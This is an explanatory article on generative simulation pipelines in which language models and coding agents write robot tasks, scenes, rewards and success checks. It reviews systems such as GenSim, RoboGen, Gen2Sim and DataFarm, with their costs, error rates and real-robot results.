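# Generated simulation environments for training and testing robots

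## What is a generative simulation pipeline?

A generative simulation pipeline is a system in which language models or other generative models produce the tasks, scenes and training signal for a robot simulator. Researchers began building such systems in 2023. Robots increasingly learn from examples, which are expensive to record on real hardware. Simulations cost little to run, but every new task used to need a programmer. Most of the work concerns manipulation, meaning robot arms that pick up, place, open or fold everyday objects. Training produces a policy, a controller that turns what the robot senses, and often an instruction, into actions. Many recent policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which build on a large pretrained model and turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions.

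### What a robot simulator computes

A simulator tracks the position, orientation and velocity of every body in a small virtual world. A physics engine moves that world forward in short steps. At each step, it adds up the forces on each body (from the robot's motors, gravity and contact with other bodies), calculates the change in velocity, and moves the body accordingly. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the step length as 4 milliseconds in the RoboTwin benchmark and 2 milliseconds in the LIBERO and RoboCasa benchmarks. One simulated second therefore takes 250 or 500 steps, and a single action from the policy lasts for tens of steps.

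A renderer draws what the robot's cameras would see. The policy receives those images, usually with the robot's joint readings. It does not receive the objects' exact coordinates, which other programs can read from the simulator. A program that can read a can's exact position has a much easier job than a policy that must find the can in an image, and simulated robot learning constantly uses this difference.

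The objects come from assets, which are 3D files that hold an object's shape, appearance, collision geometry (used by the engine for contacts) and, where present, joints and mass. A scene is a set of assets at particular positions before the robot acts. An episode is one attempt by a policy at a task in one scene, ending at success or the time limit. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a scene, such as where the can stands on the table, so that anyone can rebuild it. If a policy succeeds in S of N episodes, each with a different seed, its success rate is S/N.

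### Why real data is costly

The standard way to record real examples is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task while a computer stores the images and actions. The data is high quality because the robot actually executed every action, but collecting it takes a lot of labour. Demonstrations for RT-1, an early large robot policy, took 17 months to collect with 13 robots. *Towards Generalist Robots* (Xian, Gervet et al., 2023) points out that the resulting policy could reliably do only basic pick-and-place work.

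Recent methods collect demonstrations faster, but each one still takes human time. In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), a teleoperated demonstration takes about 48 seconds of operator time, including scene resets. The setup for dexterous hands in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) needs two people and yields 38 episodes per person-hour, or about 95 seconds of human time each. Zhang, Ma and colleagues were quoted $117 per hour of data in China (*PyRUA-DataFarm*, 2026). They used a language model to estimate the cost in North America at about $290 for labour alone, with a range of $190 to $520 depending on the assumptions.

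Simulated data has a different cost curve. Someone pays once to set up the task, and each further episode costs only computing. Zhang and colleagues write the average cost per episode as

c(N) = F/N + m,

where F is the one-time cost of the task, N the number of episodes and m the cost of each additional one. In their system, DataFarm, a coding agent builds the simulated task from a single recording of the real scene. F is about $26 and m about $0.80, so 100 episodes cost $1.06 apiece and 1,000 cost $0.83. A teleoperated episode of the same length costs $2.86 at the North American estimate and $1.16 at the Chinese quote. Against the Chinese price, then, the saving at 100 episodes is thin, and on some tasks the farm needs as many as 220 episodes to break even.

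The same pattern holds for time. The pipeline in *DREAM* (2026) takes 36 minutes on one task and 95 on another before it produces its first demonstration, and it becomes faster overall than teleoperation only after 73 and 168 demonstrations, respectively. Simulation is therefore faster when many demonstrations are needed, provided that F stays small. Until recently, F was days of a person's work.

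### What a person had to make for each task

*RLBench* (James, Ma and colleagues, 2019) shows the manual version well. The benchmark has 100 hand-designed tasks for a single robot arm, each consisting of two files. One holds the objects and a series of waypoints, which are positions the gripper should pass through. The other is a short Python program, about twenty lines long for the task of taking the lid off a saucepan. This program supplies the instruction ("take lid off the saucepan") and counts the task as complete when the gripper is grasping the lid and a proximity sensor in the scene detects the lid at the same time.

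Code of this kind is called a task program. It builds a scene, states the goal and the instruction, and checks or demonstrates completion. The success check determines whether an episode completed the task. Besides its twenty lines of code, the saucepan task needed a pan and a lid with usable collision shapes, a sensible layout, a sensor in the right spot, and waypoints that the arm could reach. RLBench includes a validation tool that attempts several demonstrations of each new task, because motion planning can fail even when the code runs.

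A policy also needs demonstrations or a reward to learn from. A demonstration is a recorded episode of the task done correctly, which the policy learns to imitate. In simulation, demonstrations usually come from a scripted expert, a program that solves the task using the exact object positions. RLBench, for example, uses a motion planner that follows waypoints. A reward is a number that scores the robot's situation as it acts. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries different actions and gradually shifts towards those that raise this number. RLBench gives a reward of +1 on completion and nothing before, which makes learning slow because a robot that moves at random will almost never lift a lid. Programmers therefore tend to write graded rewards that also give credit for progress, but designing a good one takes trial and error.

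### Putting a can in a basket

In RoboTwin 2.0's Place Can Basket task, the robot must put a can into a basket. Details differ a good deal between pipelines, but most would produce such a task in the same stages: propose it, build the scene, produce the training signal, filter, and train.

The pipeline first prompts a language model to generate a task. The prompt may list available assets or existing tasks, or just name a room. The model returns a task name, an instruction such as "put the can in the basket", and a list of the required objects.

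Next, the pipeline builds the scene. It finds a can and a basket in an asset library, or generates them, and gives them plausible sizes and masses (RoboTwin's can weighs 10 grams). It chooses a region of the table for each, within the arm's reach and far enough apart that the two don't overlap, and the seed determines their exact positions.

The language model may provide the training signal by writing a scripted expert, a program that reads the can's position, moves the gripper there, closes it, lifts the can, moves it over the basket and opens the gripper. Alternatively, the model may write a reward function. Xian and colleagues print one that GPT-4 wrote for grasping a broom. The robot gets 1 if the gripper is within 1 centimetre of the broom and the broom lies between the fingers. Otherwise, it gets minus the distance divided by 3 centimetres. A gripper 30 centimetres away thus scores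 −10, and the score rises as it approaches. The same reward with a can instead of a broom would cover the first half of the task, and a second reward would have to cover the carrying. The pipeline also needs a success check, such as code that tests whether the can is inside the basket and the gripper has let go.

Any of these pieces may be wrong, so the pipeline runs each program and discards those that crash, then discards tasks the expert cannot complete. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar check in RoboTwin's evaluation, which runs a scripted demonstration on each seed and scores the policy only on seeds where the demonstration succeeds. In *DREAM*, only about a third of the generated trials pass both the success check and a test of physical plausibility. For pipelines that use rewards instead of experts, Xian and colleagues suggest training a small policy on each task and dropping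 the tasks on which it makes no progress.

The pipeline uses what remains to train a policy. The expert repeats the task over hundreds of seeds while the simulator records images and actions, and the policy learns to reproduce the actions from only the images and the instruction. The policy therefore has to learn to locate the can in the images, because it can't look up the can's position as the expert does.

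### What came before, and what language models added

Earlier researchers had automated parts of this. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, rendered simulated scenes with random, deliberately unrealistic textures so that the real world might look like one more variation to the trained model. Their detector located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres after training only on simulated images. Others applied this technique, domain randomization, to physics as well. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually calibrate the simulator to the real robot first, then randomize around the calibrated values, hoping the range covers reality. Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022), in *ProcTHOR*, generated whole houses by rule. Their program draws a floor plan, then fills it from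 a library of 1,633 assets of 108 types. Hand-written annotations specify, for example, that a fridge goes along a wall, a television does not go on the floor, and a dining table comes with chairs. The program produced 10,000 houses in an hour on one workstation.

Randomizing textures and masses can make a policy more robust at a task someone has already written, but it doesn't always do so. Zhang and colleagues trained policies for five tasks on simulator images with conventional randomization, and these succeeded in 26 of 100 trials on a real robot. Policies trained on the same motions, but with images from a video model conditioned on real photographs, succeeded in 93. ProcTHOR generates new rooms, but its common-sense knowledge is limited to what its programmers wrote into it.

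Language models first added new kinds of task. In *GENSIM*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023) observe that earlier generators varied the objects and their positions but not the tasks. They also note that human-made benchmarks usually stopped at tens or hundreds of tasks because someone had to invent and check each one. Their system used GPT-4 to expand 10 human-written tasks to over 100.

The models also brought general knowledge about objects and places. When asked for the office of a professor who likes Star Wars, *HOLODECK* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) produced a room with an R2-D2 on the desk, a connection that someone writing rules probably wouldn't have thought to include. With ProcTHOR, a person had to write a specification for each new type of place. Yang, Sun and colleagues describe ProcTHOR as limited to four types of residential room, which is slightly unfair because Deitke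 and colleagues also show classrooms, libraries and offices.

### Where the name comes from

The term "generative simulation" goes back to the position paper by Xian and colleagues, first released in May 2023, which puts a chain of questions to GPT-4. Asked how to clean a kitchen, the model lists jobs, including sweeping the floor. It breaks the sweeping into steps, names nine objects that the kitchen would contain when the robot grasps the broom, gives their coordinates in a room 4 metres square, turns these into simulator code, and writes the reward quoted above. A language model could at least attempt every part of this, though the lack of prompt tuning shows a little in the code, which puts two of the four walls at the same point and gives neither an orientation.

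Xian and colleagues don't have the model move the robot directly because such models learned from text and images on the internet. That material contains plenty of information about what people do in kitchens and where brooms stand, but very little about the forces and joint movements needed to sweep. So the researchers use the models to the "greatest extent of their capabilities, but not further", and leave physical skill to practice in simulation.

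RoboGen, released later in 2023, adopted both the name and this division of labour. It uses language models to generate tasks, object knowledge and training supervision, and leaves the motor commands to learning methods that can try them out in the simulated physics. *Gen2Sim* (Katara, Xian and Fragkiadaki, 2023) describes its system as the first realisation of the position paper's idea, and the RoboGen paper likewise describes its system as an initial one. The groups overlap, so there is not much of a dispute over priority. DataFarm, from November 2026, keeps the same division: its agent writes the scene, the scripted expert and the success check, while the simulator determines the motion.

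### Training a policy and testing one

Simulation has long been used for both training and verification. *ReGen* (2025) notes that verification has its own research community, alongside the large effort to train policies in simulation. The pipelines of 2023 were mainly for training, and they typically produced a set of demonstrations or a newly learned skill. The doctoral thesis *A Generative Paradigm for Building Generalist Robots* (Zhou, 2024; the same person is listed as Xian on the position paper) lists evaluation metrics among the things that people had been making by hand.

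Newer platforms cover both training and testing. In *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026), a language model writes the instructions and evaluation protocols, and a vision-language model scores the episodes. *EmbodiedStudio* (2026) combines scene authoring, robot execution and success checks in one system for learning and evaluation. The same task program can serve either purpose. In the can-and-basket scene, running the scripted expert produces a demonstration from which a policy can learn, while running a finished policy with its parameters fixed produces a success or failure that counts toward that policy's success rate.

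## How does a language model write a robot task as code?

In GenSim, Wang and colleagues treat a task as a program. They define the task by its code and instruction template, regardless of the scene, so running the program with a new random seed produces a new scene of the same task. A language model can write the program as text, and a computer can run it immediately to test whether it works.

The programs build on Ravens, a benchmark of tabletop tasks for an arm with a suction gripper. Every action in Ravens is a pick-and-place or a push, described by two gripper poses (each a position and an orientation). GPT-4 can therefore specify which object belongs where and leave the arm movements to the scripted expert.

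### From an idea to the task library

GenSim uses a chain of prompts, starting with one that has GPT-4 describe a new task in words. This prompt lists the available assets, shows some good tasks, names all the earlier ones to avoid repeats, and explains what is wrong with a few bad ones. GPT-4 returns a name, a one-sentence description and a list of assets. One result is `build-car`, whose description calls for blocks and cylinders, although its asset list contains blocks and balls.

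The next step is retrieval, in which GPT-4 picks a few reference programs for the new task from GenSim's task library. The library stores finished programs and starts with 10 human-written ones. For an arch of coloured blocks, GPT-4 picked four programs, including one for a block tower and one for another arch. The references show the structure of a Ravens task, which loads the assets, places them, and then adds the goals. GPT-4 writes the new program with these references in its prompt.

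GenSim then runs the program, which must parse as valid Python, build its scene without an error, and let the scripted expert reach every subgoal and collect the full reward. If the program passes, GPT-4 reviews the task it wrote. It is given the description, the code and the current library, and judges whether the task is interesting enough to add and whether the code matches the description. GenSim runs this review three times in parallel and admits the task only if the answers agree.

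The review can catch mistakes. In one proposed task, the robot had to move L-shaped blocks into new fixtures in a fixed colour order from left to right. One answer was to reject it as a near-copy of an existing task. Another identified a mistake in the code, which placed the fixtures at random, so the colours would not run from left to right. But duplicates still got through. Wang and colleagues list three tasks with different names that all amount to putting coloured objects into coloured bowls. Since every admitted program can become a reference for later ones, the library also tends to repeat the kinds of task it already contains, with many that involve matching colours and very few that involve ropes.

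This is the exploratory mode, in which GPT-4 decides what to make. In the goal-directed mode, a user names a target task, and the model writes code for it or proposes simpler tasks that lead up to it. The researchers compared models in the goal-directed mode because it mostly tests coding, whereas the exploratory mode needs some invention. They gave each model three attempts at each of a set of task names held out from the library. GPT-4 did best. Code Llama, an open model, copied the example program from the prompt whatever the task was, but after fine-tuning (further training) on the GPT-4 tasks, it came close to GPT-3.5.

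### Inside one generated program

In `color-ordered-insertion`, the robot must put four L-shaped blocks into four fixtures of matching colours. The program first sets a limit of 20 steps and an instruction template. A function called `reset`, which runs at the start of every episode, does everything else:

1. It lists four colours: red, blue, green and yellow.
2. For each colour, it draws a random pose on the table and loads a fixture there, 12 centimetres square and 2 centimetres high. It marks the fixture as fixed.
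3. For each colour, it draws another random pose and loads an L-shaped block about 4 centimetres across.
4. For each block, it adds a goal. The target is the pose of the fixture of the same colour, and both position and rotation count. Reaching the target earns a quarter of the total reward. The goal also holds the instruction, with the colour filled in.

The last step supplies the goal and the instruction. The scripted expert takes its target from the goal, the reward compares the block's final pose with that same target, and the policy receives the instruction. Because the expert and the reward use the same target, if GPT-4 writes the wrong one, the expert moves the block to the wrong place and still receives full reward. The instruction can also describe a different target, and the program doesn't check whether the two match.

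Even this task has a small fault of that kind. The instruction is to put the red block "in the L shape hole", but there are four such holes on the table. A policy trained on the demonstrations can learn that the colours should match, but one trained elsewhere would have to guess which hole to use.

A second program, `four-corner-pyramid-challenge`, is worse. Its instruction is to build a pyramid in each of four zones "with the sequence red, blue, green, and yellow from bottom to top". But the target positions in the code put a red, a blue and a green block side by side on the bottom row of each zone, with a yellow one resting above the red and the blue. An expert following the code would build this and get the full reward, while a policy that followed the instruction would lose points.

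### Three pass rates and a human check

Wang and colleagues measure the quality of generated programs with three pass rates. "Syntax-correct" is the share that parses and has the right format. "Runtime-verified" is the share that also runs, which rules out missing assets and many errors of logic. "Task completed" is the share for which the expert also finishes a demonstration. Each rate counts only programs that passed the one before, so

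completed ≤ runs ≤ syntax-correct.

The researchers used these rates to show that asking for the description and the code in separate prompts, with examples from the library, works better than asking for both at once.

The rates miss mismatched instructions, as the researchers acknowledge. One of their examples has instructions such as "place the red cylinder on the red stand", while the code tries to stack as many cylinders as possible on the same block. In another, the description asks the robot to sort blocks into bowls and then stack the bowls, but the code never implements the stacking. A program can also pass all three and be a duplicate, or be too hard for any policy to learn. (The third rate has the opposite problem too, since it discards tasks that are possible but beyond the expert, which matters more once the tasks serve as a test.)

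For this reason, the researchers put a person at the end of the pipeline. Three people with different amounts of simulation experience judged 30 generated tasks, usually by watching a video and checking whether the robot's actions matched the instruction. They spent an average of only 5, 13 and 17 seconds per task and accepted 63%, 80% and 41% of the tasks, respectively. Even the most lenient of them rejected a fifth of the tasks, and they disagreed so much that whether a task counts as "human-verified" depends heavily on who checked it.

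### Were the generated tasks useful for training?

GenSim produced 120 tasks in total. On ten of them, policies trained with 200 demonstrations reached an average success rate of 75.8%, against 76.6% for human-written tasks. When one policy learned many tasks together, the figures were 74.1% and 76.1%. The average covers a wide spread, from 99.2% for inserting coloured spheres to 27.7% for pushing piles along a line. (These are probably not strict success rates, because the Ravens score gives partial credit.)

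The generated tasks were therefore about as learnable as the human-written ones. This is only weak evidence that their instructions were right, because a policy that learns a single task can ignore the instruction. Wang and colleagues note that a bad instruction won't show up in single-task training but might hurt a policy that learns many tasks.

The real-robot experiment is better evidence that the tasks were useful. The researchers pretrained policies in simulation, fine-tuned them on real data, and tested them on an arm with a suction gripper, with 10 trials on each of 12 tasks:

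| Simulated tasks used for pretraining | Successes in 120 real trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 27.5% |
| Human-written tasks only | 47 | 39.2% |
| 50 generated tasks | 56 | 46.7% |
| 70 generated tasks | 75 | 62.5% |

The policy pretrained on 70 generated tasks beat the one pretrained on human-written tasks in 10 of the 12 tasks and tied in the other two. All four policies in the table also used real data from 10 to 25 recorded episodes per task, which the researchers expanded by relabelling them with new instructions. Without this step, success was zero on every task.

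It's also hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the quality of GPT-4's tasks and how much from their number. No policy was pretrained on 70 human-written tasks for comparison, presumably because nobody had written that many. The improvement from 50 to 70 generated tasks suggests that quantity matters a lot, which still favours a system that can supply tasks with little human effort.

### GenSim2 and objects with joints

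Robots need to do much more than pick things up from above and put them down. *GenSim2* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) moved on to objects with joints, such as laptops, drawers, safes and boxes with lids. The system generated 100 tasks, half of them single motions and half longer sequences, such as opening a box, placing a ball inside and closing it. It builds these sequences either by proposing a long task and splitting it up or by combining existing short tasks.

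A start and an end pose no longer describe the whole motion, because a gripper opening a lid has to follow the lid's arc. The researchers therefore use a planner based on keypoints, which are marked points on an object, such as a spot on the edge of a lid. A person marks one to three of them per asset, which takes about 8 seconds. The pipeline then works as follows:

1. It runs the generated task code and renders an image of the scene.
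2. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, receives the image and the keypoints and writes constraints on how the gripper should meet the object.
3. An optimiser finds a gripper pose that satisfies the constraints.
4. GPT-4V adds the movements before and after contact, such as approaching the lid and then lifting it.

Because the constraints refer to points on the object, the same plan can work for another box in another place. When the planner can't solve a task, as with some tasks involving thin objects, a language model writes a reward and the robot learns the task through reinforcement learning instead.

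Hua and colleagues report an execution rate (how often the pipeline finishes without an error) and a solution rate (how often it also solves the task). For single motions, GenSim2 and the earlier RoboGen both had an execution rate of 94%, but the solution rate was 78% for GenSim2 and 58% for RoboGen. Getting code to run was no longer the main difficulty. For long tasks, GenSim2 had a solution rate of 68% when it combined existing short tasks. When it started with a long task and split it into shorter ones, the rate was 54% with GPT-4 and 60% with o1, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). RoboGen's rate on long tasks was 43%.

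People still had to help. The system could reject a failed plan and ask for another, but GPT-4V was unreliable at judging plans from images and sometimes gave irrelevant answers. One of the long tasks, preparing breakfast in seven steps, was so complex that a person had to teleoperate the robot. In a small study with three users, making a task and its solution took 2.7 to 4.9 minutes with GenSim2 and 7.7 to 13 minutes by hand. Over 90% of the time with GenSim2 was spent waiting for the language model.

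The researchers compared three policies on a real arm, using eight tasks with 10 trials each. The policy trained on 10 real demonstrations per task had an average success rate of 36%, the one trained on 100 simulated demonstrations per task had 43%, and the one trained on both had 58%. The first two differ by only five trials out of 80, so simulated data alone was perhaps as good as a little real data. The gain from combining them is more convincing, though uneven. The combined policy never opened a box, while the simulation-only policy did so in five of 10 trials. Unlike GenSim's policies, the simulation-only policy worked without any real data. Its input was colourless point clouds, sets of 3D points measured by depth cameras, so unrealistic simulated textures couldn't affect it.

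### From prompt chains to coding agents

In 2023, Wang and colleagues collected coding errors from GPT-4 that look elementary now. The model loaded files that did not exist, tried to read a third entry from a pose that had only two, and set a random pose as the target. The researchers listed these errors in an "error book" and included it in later prompts.

*AnyTask* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write five functions for each task: one to randomise the scene, one to check success, one to describe the scene's state, one to give a reward and one to act as a scripted expert. In a test of the scene, state and success functions, 64% of programs from OpenAI's o1-mini ran without crashing, as did 84% from the newer o3-mini. Most errors were in `reset`, which has to work out positions and rotations. After the researchers summarised the errors and revised the prompt to address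 them, o3-mini reached 96%.

AnyTask also addresses mismatched instructions by having the model write the success check first and then reword the instruction to fit the check, including any numbers in it. In the prompt's example, "pick up an apple" becomes an instruction to lift the apple by half of the robot's reach, because this is what the code tests. The instruction and the code should then agree, but the instruction may no longer resemble anything a person would ask for, and if the check tests the wrong thing, the instruction will be wrong too. The model is also given the check when it writes the expert, and is prompted to make the two match.

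Code that runs may still define a task that no expert can solve. Gong and colleagues tried several kinds of expert on more than 400 tasks and counted a task as solved if an expert succeeded in over 10% of attempts, a low bar. Together, the experts solved 90% of lifting tasks, 54% of stacking tasks and 33% of drawer tasks. When a vision-language model analyzed recordings of the attempts and the system rewrote the expert's code, the share of lifting tasks solved by one kind of expert rose from 58% to 81%. Policies trained on 1,000 generated demonstrations per task, with no real data, succeeded in 44% of trials on a real arm, over eight tasks with 30 trials each. Like GenSim2's policies, these used point clouds.

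In 2026, coding agents have largely replaced the fixed chain of prompts. These agents are language models that run their own code, read the results and decide what to change. *EmbodiedSmith* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent five tools: build, run, inspect, revise and finish. "Build" submits a plan, and ordinary software checks that its objects exist and that it covers every requirement. "Run" simulates the plan with a chosen seed. "Inspect" uses a separate vision-language model as a reviewer. If something fails, the agent can move the robot or correct a grasp, but the revised plan must pass all the checks again. In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), an agent running in Anthropic's Claude Code similarly uses screenshots to correct its 3D environments.

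*EmbodiedStudio* tested how much this feedback helps. Over 50 requests, the full system scored 79.8 out of 100 for physical stability. The score fell to 60.4 without revision based on simulator feedback, and to 59.4 without the independent reviewer. Scores for matching the request and for being ready for the task stayed above 96 in every version. This suggests that a current model can write down what a scene should contain almost without help, but needs to run the scene to find out whether things fall over.

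An agent's first program for a robot task often fails. In *RESET* (2026), first programs succeeded on an average of 27% of simulated layouts the agent had not seen. Three first attempts at the same task scored 70%, 0% and 36%, and on the four hardest tasks the first program never worked. Several rounds of running and fixing the code are affordable, though. In *DemoFoundry* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on GPT-6 Astra planned and programmed each task from a picture of the scene, then corrected its code after trial runs, for about $9 per task.

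Agents now write benchmarks as well as training tasks. Claude models wrote most of the simulation, scene and grading code for *HospitalBench* (2026), which tests robots on long chains of hospital tasks. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of coding agents for physical systems, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that writing such programs is becoming cheap, while trustworthy evidence about what they do remains expensive. The $9 task is consistent with the first claim.

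Working code doesn't guarantee useful training data either. In the *DemoFoundry* experiments, a VLA model trained on 50 real demonstrations per task succeeded in 62% of real trials. Adding 100 simulated demonstrations per task raised that only to 63%. When a video model turned the simulated recordings into realistic footage, success rose to 82%. Without real demonstrations, training on 50 simulated trajectories per task gave 28% success with the simulator's own images and 60% with the realistic ones. The trajectories were the same, so the gap comes from appearance alone, as in the DataFarm trials.

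## How do pipelines generate rewards and learn the proposed skill?

GenSim's scripted expert only has to pick, place and push. Pulling open a microwave door or turning a timer knob is harder to script, so RoboGen and Gen2Sim have a language model write a reward, and the robot finds the motion by trial and error. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *RoboGen*, use rewards for only some parts of a task, and GPT-4 decides which parts. (This is Yufei Wang; Lirui Wang led the work on GenSim.)

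### From a microwave to a bowl of soup

RoboGen usually starts by picking an object at random from a list of household items, many of them from PartNet-Mobility, a library of 3D objects with working joints. The library file for a microwave, for example, describes it as a tree of rigid parts, or links, with joints between them. `joint_0` is the hinge of the door and `joint_1` turns the timer knob. The prompt to GPT-4 contains this tree, a label for each part and a worked example about an oven.

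GPT-4 returns several tasks, such as "heat up a bowl of soup", in which the arm puts the bowl in the microwave, closes the door and sets the timer. GPT-4 also lists the extra objects the task needs (a bowl of soup) and the relevant links and joints (the door, the knob and their two joints). The prompt excludes some tasks, such as disassembling or cleaning the object. For soft materials and legged robots, the prompt contains example tasks instead of an object.

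The next prompts build the scene:

1. **Assets.** GPT-4 describes each object it needs, plus a few that only make the scene more realistic. (The researchers' example for the soup task adds a plate, a sponge and an oven.) RoboGen then searches Objaverse, a library of over 800,000 3D objects, for the ten whose descriptions match best. Many descriptions are unreliable, so a vision-language model, Gemini Pro, writes a caption for an image of each candidate, and GPT-4 judges from the caption whether the object suits the task.
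2. **Sizes.** Library objects often have implausible sizes, so GPT-4 sets new ones. They should match everyday life and each other, since the bowl has to fit in the microwave.
3. **Joint angles.** GPT-4 gives each relevant joint a starting value from 0 (its lower limit) to 1 (its upper limit). The prompt tells it to assume that 0 is the natural state, such as a closed door. A robot that has to open the microwave therefore starts with the door at 0.
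4. **Positions.** GPT-4 supplies coordinates and any special relation, such as a document that starts inside a safe. The soup has to start outside the microwave. If two objects overlap, ordinary code pushes them apart.

### An algorithm for each sub-task

GPT-4 then splits the task into sub-tasks. A close variant of the soup task, in which the robot sets the bowl on the microwave's tray and turns the timer, has seven. Wang and colleagues print the complete output for another task with seven parts, throwing trash away. The robot grasps the lid of the trash can, opens it, grasps the trash, puts it in the can, lets go, grasps the lid again and closes it. For each sub-task, GPT-4 chooses one of three methods:

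- **Motion planning** computes a path that avoids collisions, which suits reaching and grasping. To grasp the lid, RoboGen picks a random point on its surface, plans a path to a spot 3 centimetres above that point, and moves in until the gripper touches. The gripper is a suction cup, so it doesn't need to close its fingers around anything.
- **Reinforcement learning** suits sustained contact, such as swinging a door or turning a knob. GPT-4 writes the reward.
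- **Trajectory optimisation** suits soft materials such as dough. It needs a simulator that can calculate how a small change in each action would alter the final shape. RoboGen uses these calculations to improve the whole sequence of actions 300 times. The score is the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the particles of dough would have to travel to form the target shape.

In the trash task, GPT-4 assigned ready-made actions to the three grasps and the release, and reinforcement learning to the other three sub-tasks. It also wrote a success check for each one. The lid counts as open when its joint is in the top 10% of its range. The trash counts as inside when its centre lies within a box around the body of the can, shrunk by 5% on each side.

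The robot learns the sub-tasks in order. RoboGen runs the learning algorithm eight times on each, and the end state with the highest reward becomes the start of the next sub-task. A sub-task that needs reinforcement learning takes two to three hours, and a whole task takes four to five hours on average. A task that needs only planning usually takes less than ten minutes.

For manipulation, the learned policies receive the exact state of the objects instead of camera images. They are therefore mainly used, like scripted experts, to produce demonstrations from which an image-based policy can learn.

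### Gen2Sim's objects

Gen2Sim works similarly, but it can also make its own rigid objects from photographs, web images or the output of an image generator. Katara and colleagues turn each picture into a 3D asset using Zero-1-to-3, a model that predicts how an object in a picture would look from another angle. The program renders a rough 3D shape from a random angle, uses Zero-1-to-3 to estimate how plausible that view is, and adjusts the shape to make it more plausible. It also keeps the view from the original angle close to the picture. Repeating this many times produces a textured mesh.

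The mesh has no mass and no real size, so GPT-4 supplies a range for each. An avocado gets 150 to 250 grams and a length of 10 to 12 centimetres, while a watermelon gets 5 to 7 kilograms. Ordinary software then uses the mass and shape to calculate how hard the object is to rotate. The ranges let the pipeline vary an object while keeping it realistic. Most of the published values look reasonable, but GPT-4's corn is 10 to 15 centimetres long and 8 to 12 wide, which is very wide for a cob.

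This method can produce a cup from a photograph, but it can't produce working joints, so a microwave with a door that opens still has to come from a handmade library.

### A reward for opening the microwave

Gen2Sim's prompt to GPT-4 describes the objects in the scene, lists the functions that read the simulator's state, and gives worked examples. One example splits "put the cup in the microwave" into opening the door, picking up the cup and placing it inside. Another is the code for a task called `OpenMicrowaveDoor`, which Katara (2024) prints in full in *Scaling up Robot Skill Learning with Generative Simulation*. GPT-4 is meant to imitate the form of this code, so the code isn't evidence of how well GPT-4 writes rewards.

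Let d be the distance from the gripper to the door handle and q the position of the door's joint, which runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). The code calculates

cost = d − q,

reward = −cost = q − d,

success = |q − 1| < 0.1.

Suppose the gripper starts 40 centimetres from a closed door. With distances in metres, the reward is 0 − 0.40 = −0.40. Now compare two later states:

| State | d | q | Reward | Distance from the open limit | Success? |
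|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper at the handle, door mostly open | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.15 | No |
| Gripper half a metre away, door almost fully open | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Yes |

The reward guides learning even before the door moves. It rises by 0.1 when the gripper moves 10 centimetres closer to the handle, and rises further as the gripper pulls the door open. The success line alone would give no such guidance, because it returns "no" until the door is almost fully open.

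But the success line alone determines the result, and only the state with the lower reward counts as a success. The success line doesn't use d or test how the door was opened, so a robot would pass even if it hooked the door with its elbow or knocked over the soup on the way.

The weights in a reward also matter. For a fridge door, the example in RoboGen's prompt counts the joint's distance from its limit five times as heavily as the gripper's distance from the door:

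reward = −d − 5|q − q_max|,

where q_max is the joint's upper limit. With the numbers in the table, this gives −0.77 for the mostly open door and −0.75 for the almost fully open one, so the order flips, though only just. This matters in RoboGen because the pipeline selects end states by reward. With poor weights, it could pass on a half-finished sub-task even when another of the eight runs had succeeded.

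Both parts of the microwave code also assume that q increases as the door opens. On an asset where q decreases instead, the episode would start with the door open, and a robot that pushed it shut would get a high reward and pass the success check. The code would run without an error, and the success rate would look fine.

Katara and colleagues train a separate policy for each sub-task. Once one is learned, training on the next starts from states close to where the previous sub-task ended, so that the policies can run in sequence. They write that the policies solve their tasks once training converges, but they give no success rates. To test on a real arm, they built a simulated copy of their laboratory set-up, trained the robot there, and replayed the resulting joint movements on the arm. This worked, but a replay can't adjust if an object is slightly out of place, so the test gives little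 evidence of how a policy would perform in a real kitchen.

### Nineteen errors in 155 tasks

Wang and colleagues inspected 155 of RoboGen's manipulation tasks by hand and found errors in 19, or 12%. Thirteen were errors in the scene and six were errors in the training supervision, meaning the rewards and the split into sub-tasks. Their itemised list breaks down as follows:

| Where | Error | Tasks | Example |
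|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | The asset can't do what the task needs | 9 | A printer has no movable paper tray |
| Scene | The starting joint value means the opposite | 2 | Eyeglasses start unfolded in a task to unfold them |
| Scene | Objects don't fit together precisely enough | 2 | Staples don't match the stapler |
| Supervision | The reward encourages the opposite action | 2 | A reward for folding a chair encourages unfolding it |
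| Supervision | The reward misses a repeated motion | 2 | Knocking on a door |
| Supervision | The reward uses an undefined variable | 1 | "Standard time" for setting a clock |
| Supervision | Other reward error | 1 | Carrying an object through a door |

Nearly half of the errors came from assets that looked right but lacked a function. The joint tree shows GPT-4 that a kettle has a movable lid but not that the lid can't come off, so GPT-4 proposed filling the kettle with water. A better language model wouldn't necessarily solve this, because the missing information is in the 3D file. Wang and colleagues think generating assets with the right functions may need more fundamental research.

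Four of the 19 errors come from the assumption about joint values, two in scenes and two in rewards. The researchers suggest having a vision-language model look at the object to check whether 0 means open or closed, which seems an easy fix. Of the six supervision errors, only the undefined variable would clearly stop the program. With the other five, the robot still has something to learn, but it isn't the task described.

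RoboGen's 12% error rate is low for a system from 2023, but its developers were judging their own work. GenSim's reviewers disagreed widely about which tasks to accept, so another inspector might well have found a different rate for RoboGen.

### How often the robot learned the skill

Correct code doesn't guarantee that the robot will learn. Learning involves chance, so Wang and colleagues repeated the training several times on each of 69 tasks and counted the runs that produced the skill. The mean success rate was 0.774 overall, 0.745 for the 50 tasks with jointed objects, and 0.83 for the 12 tasks for legged robots. A person judged from a video whether each learned policy had succeeded, so these figures don't depend on GPT-4's success checks.

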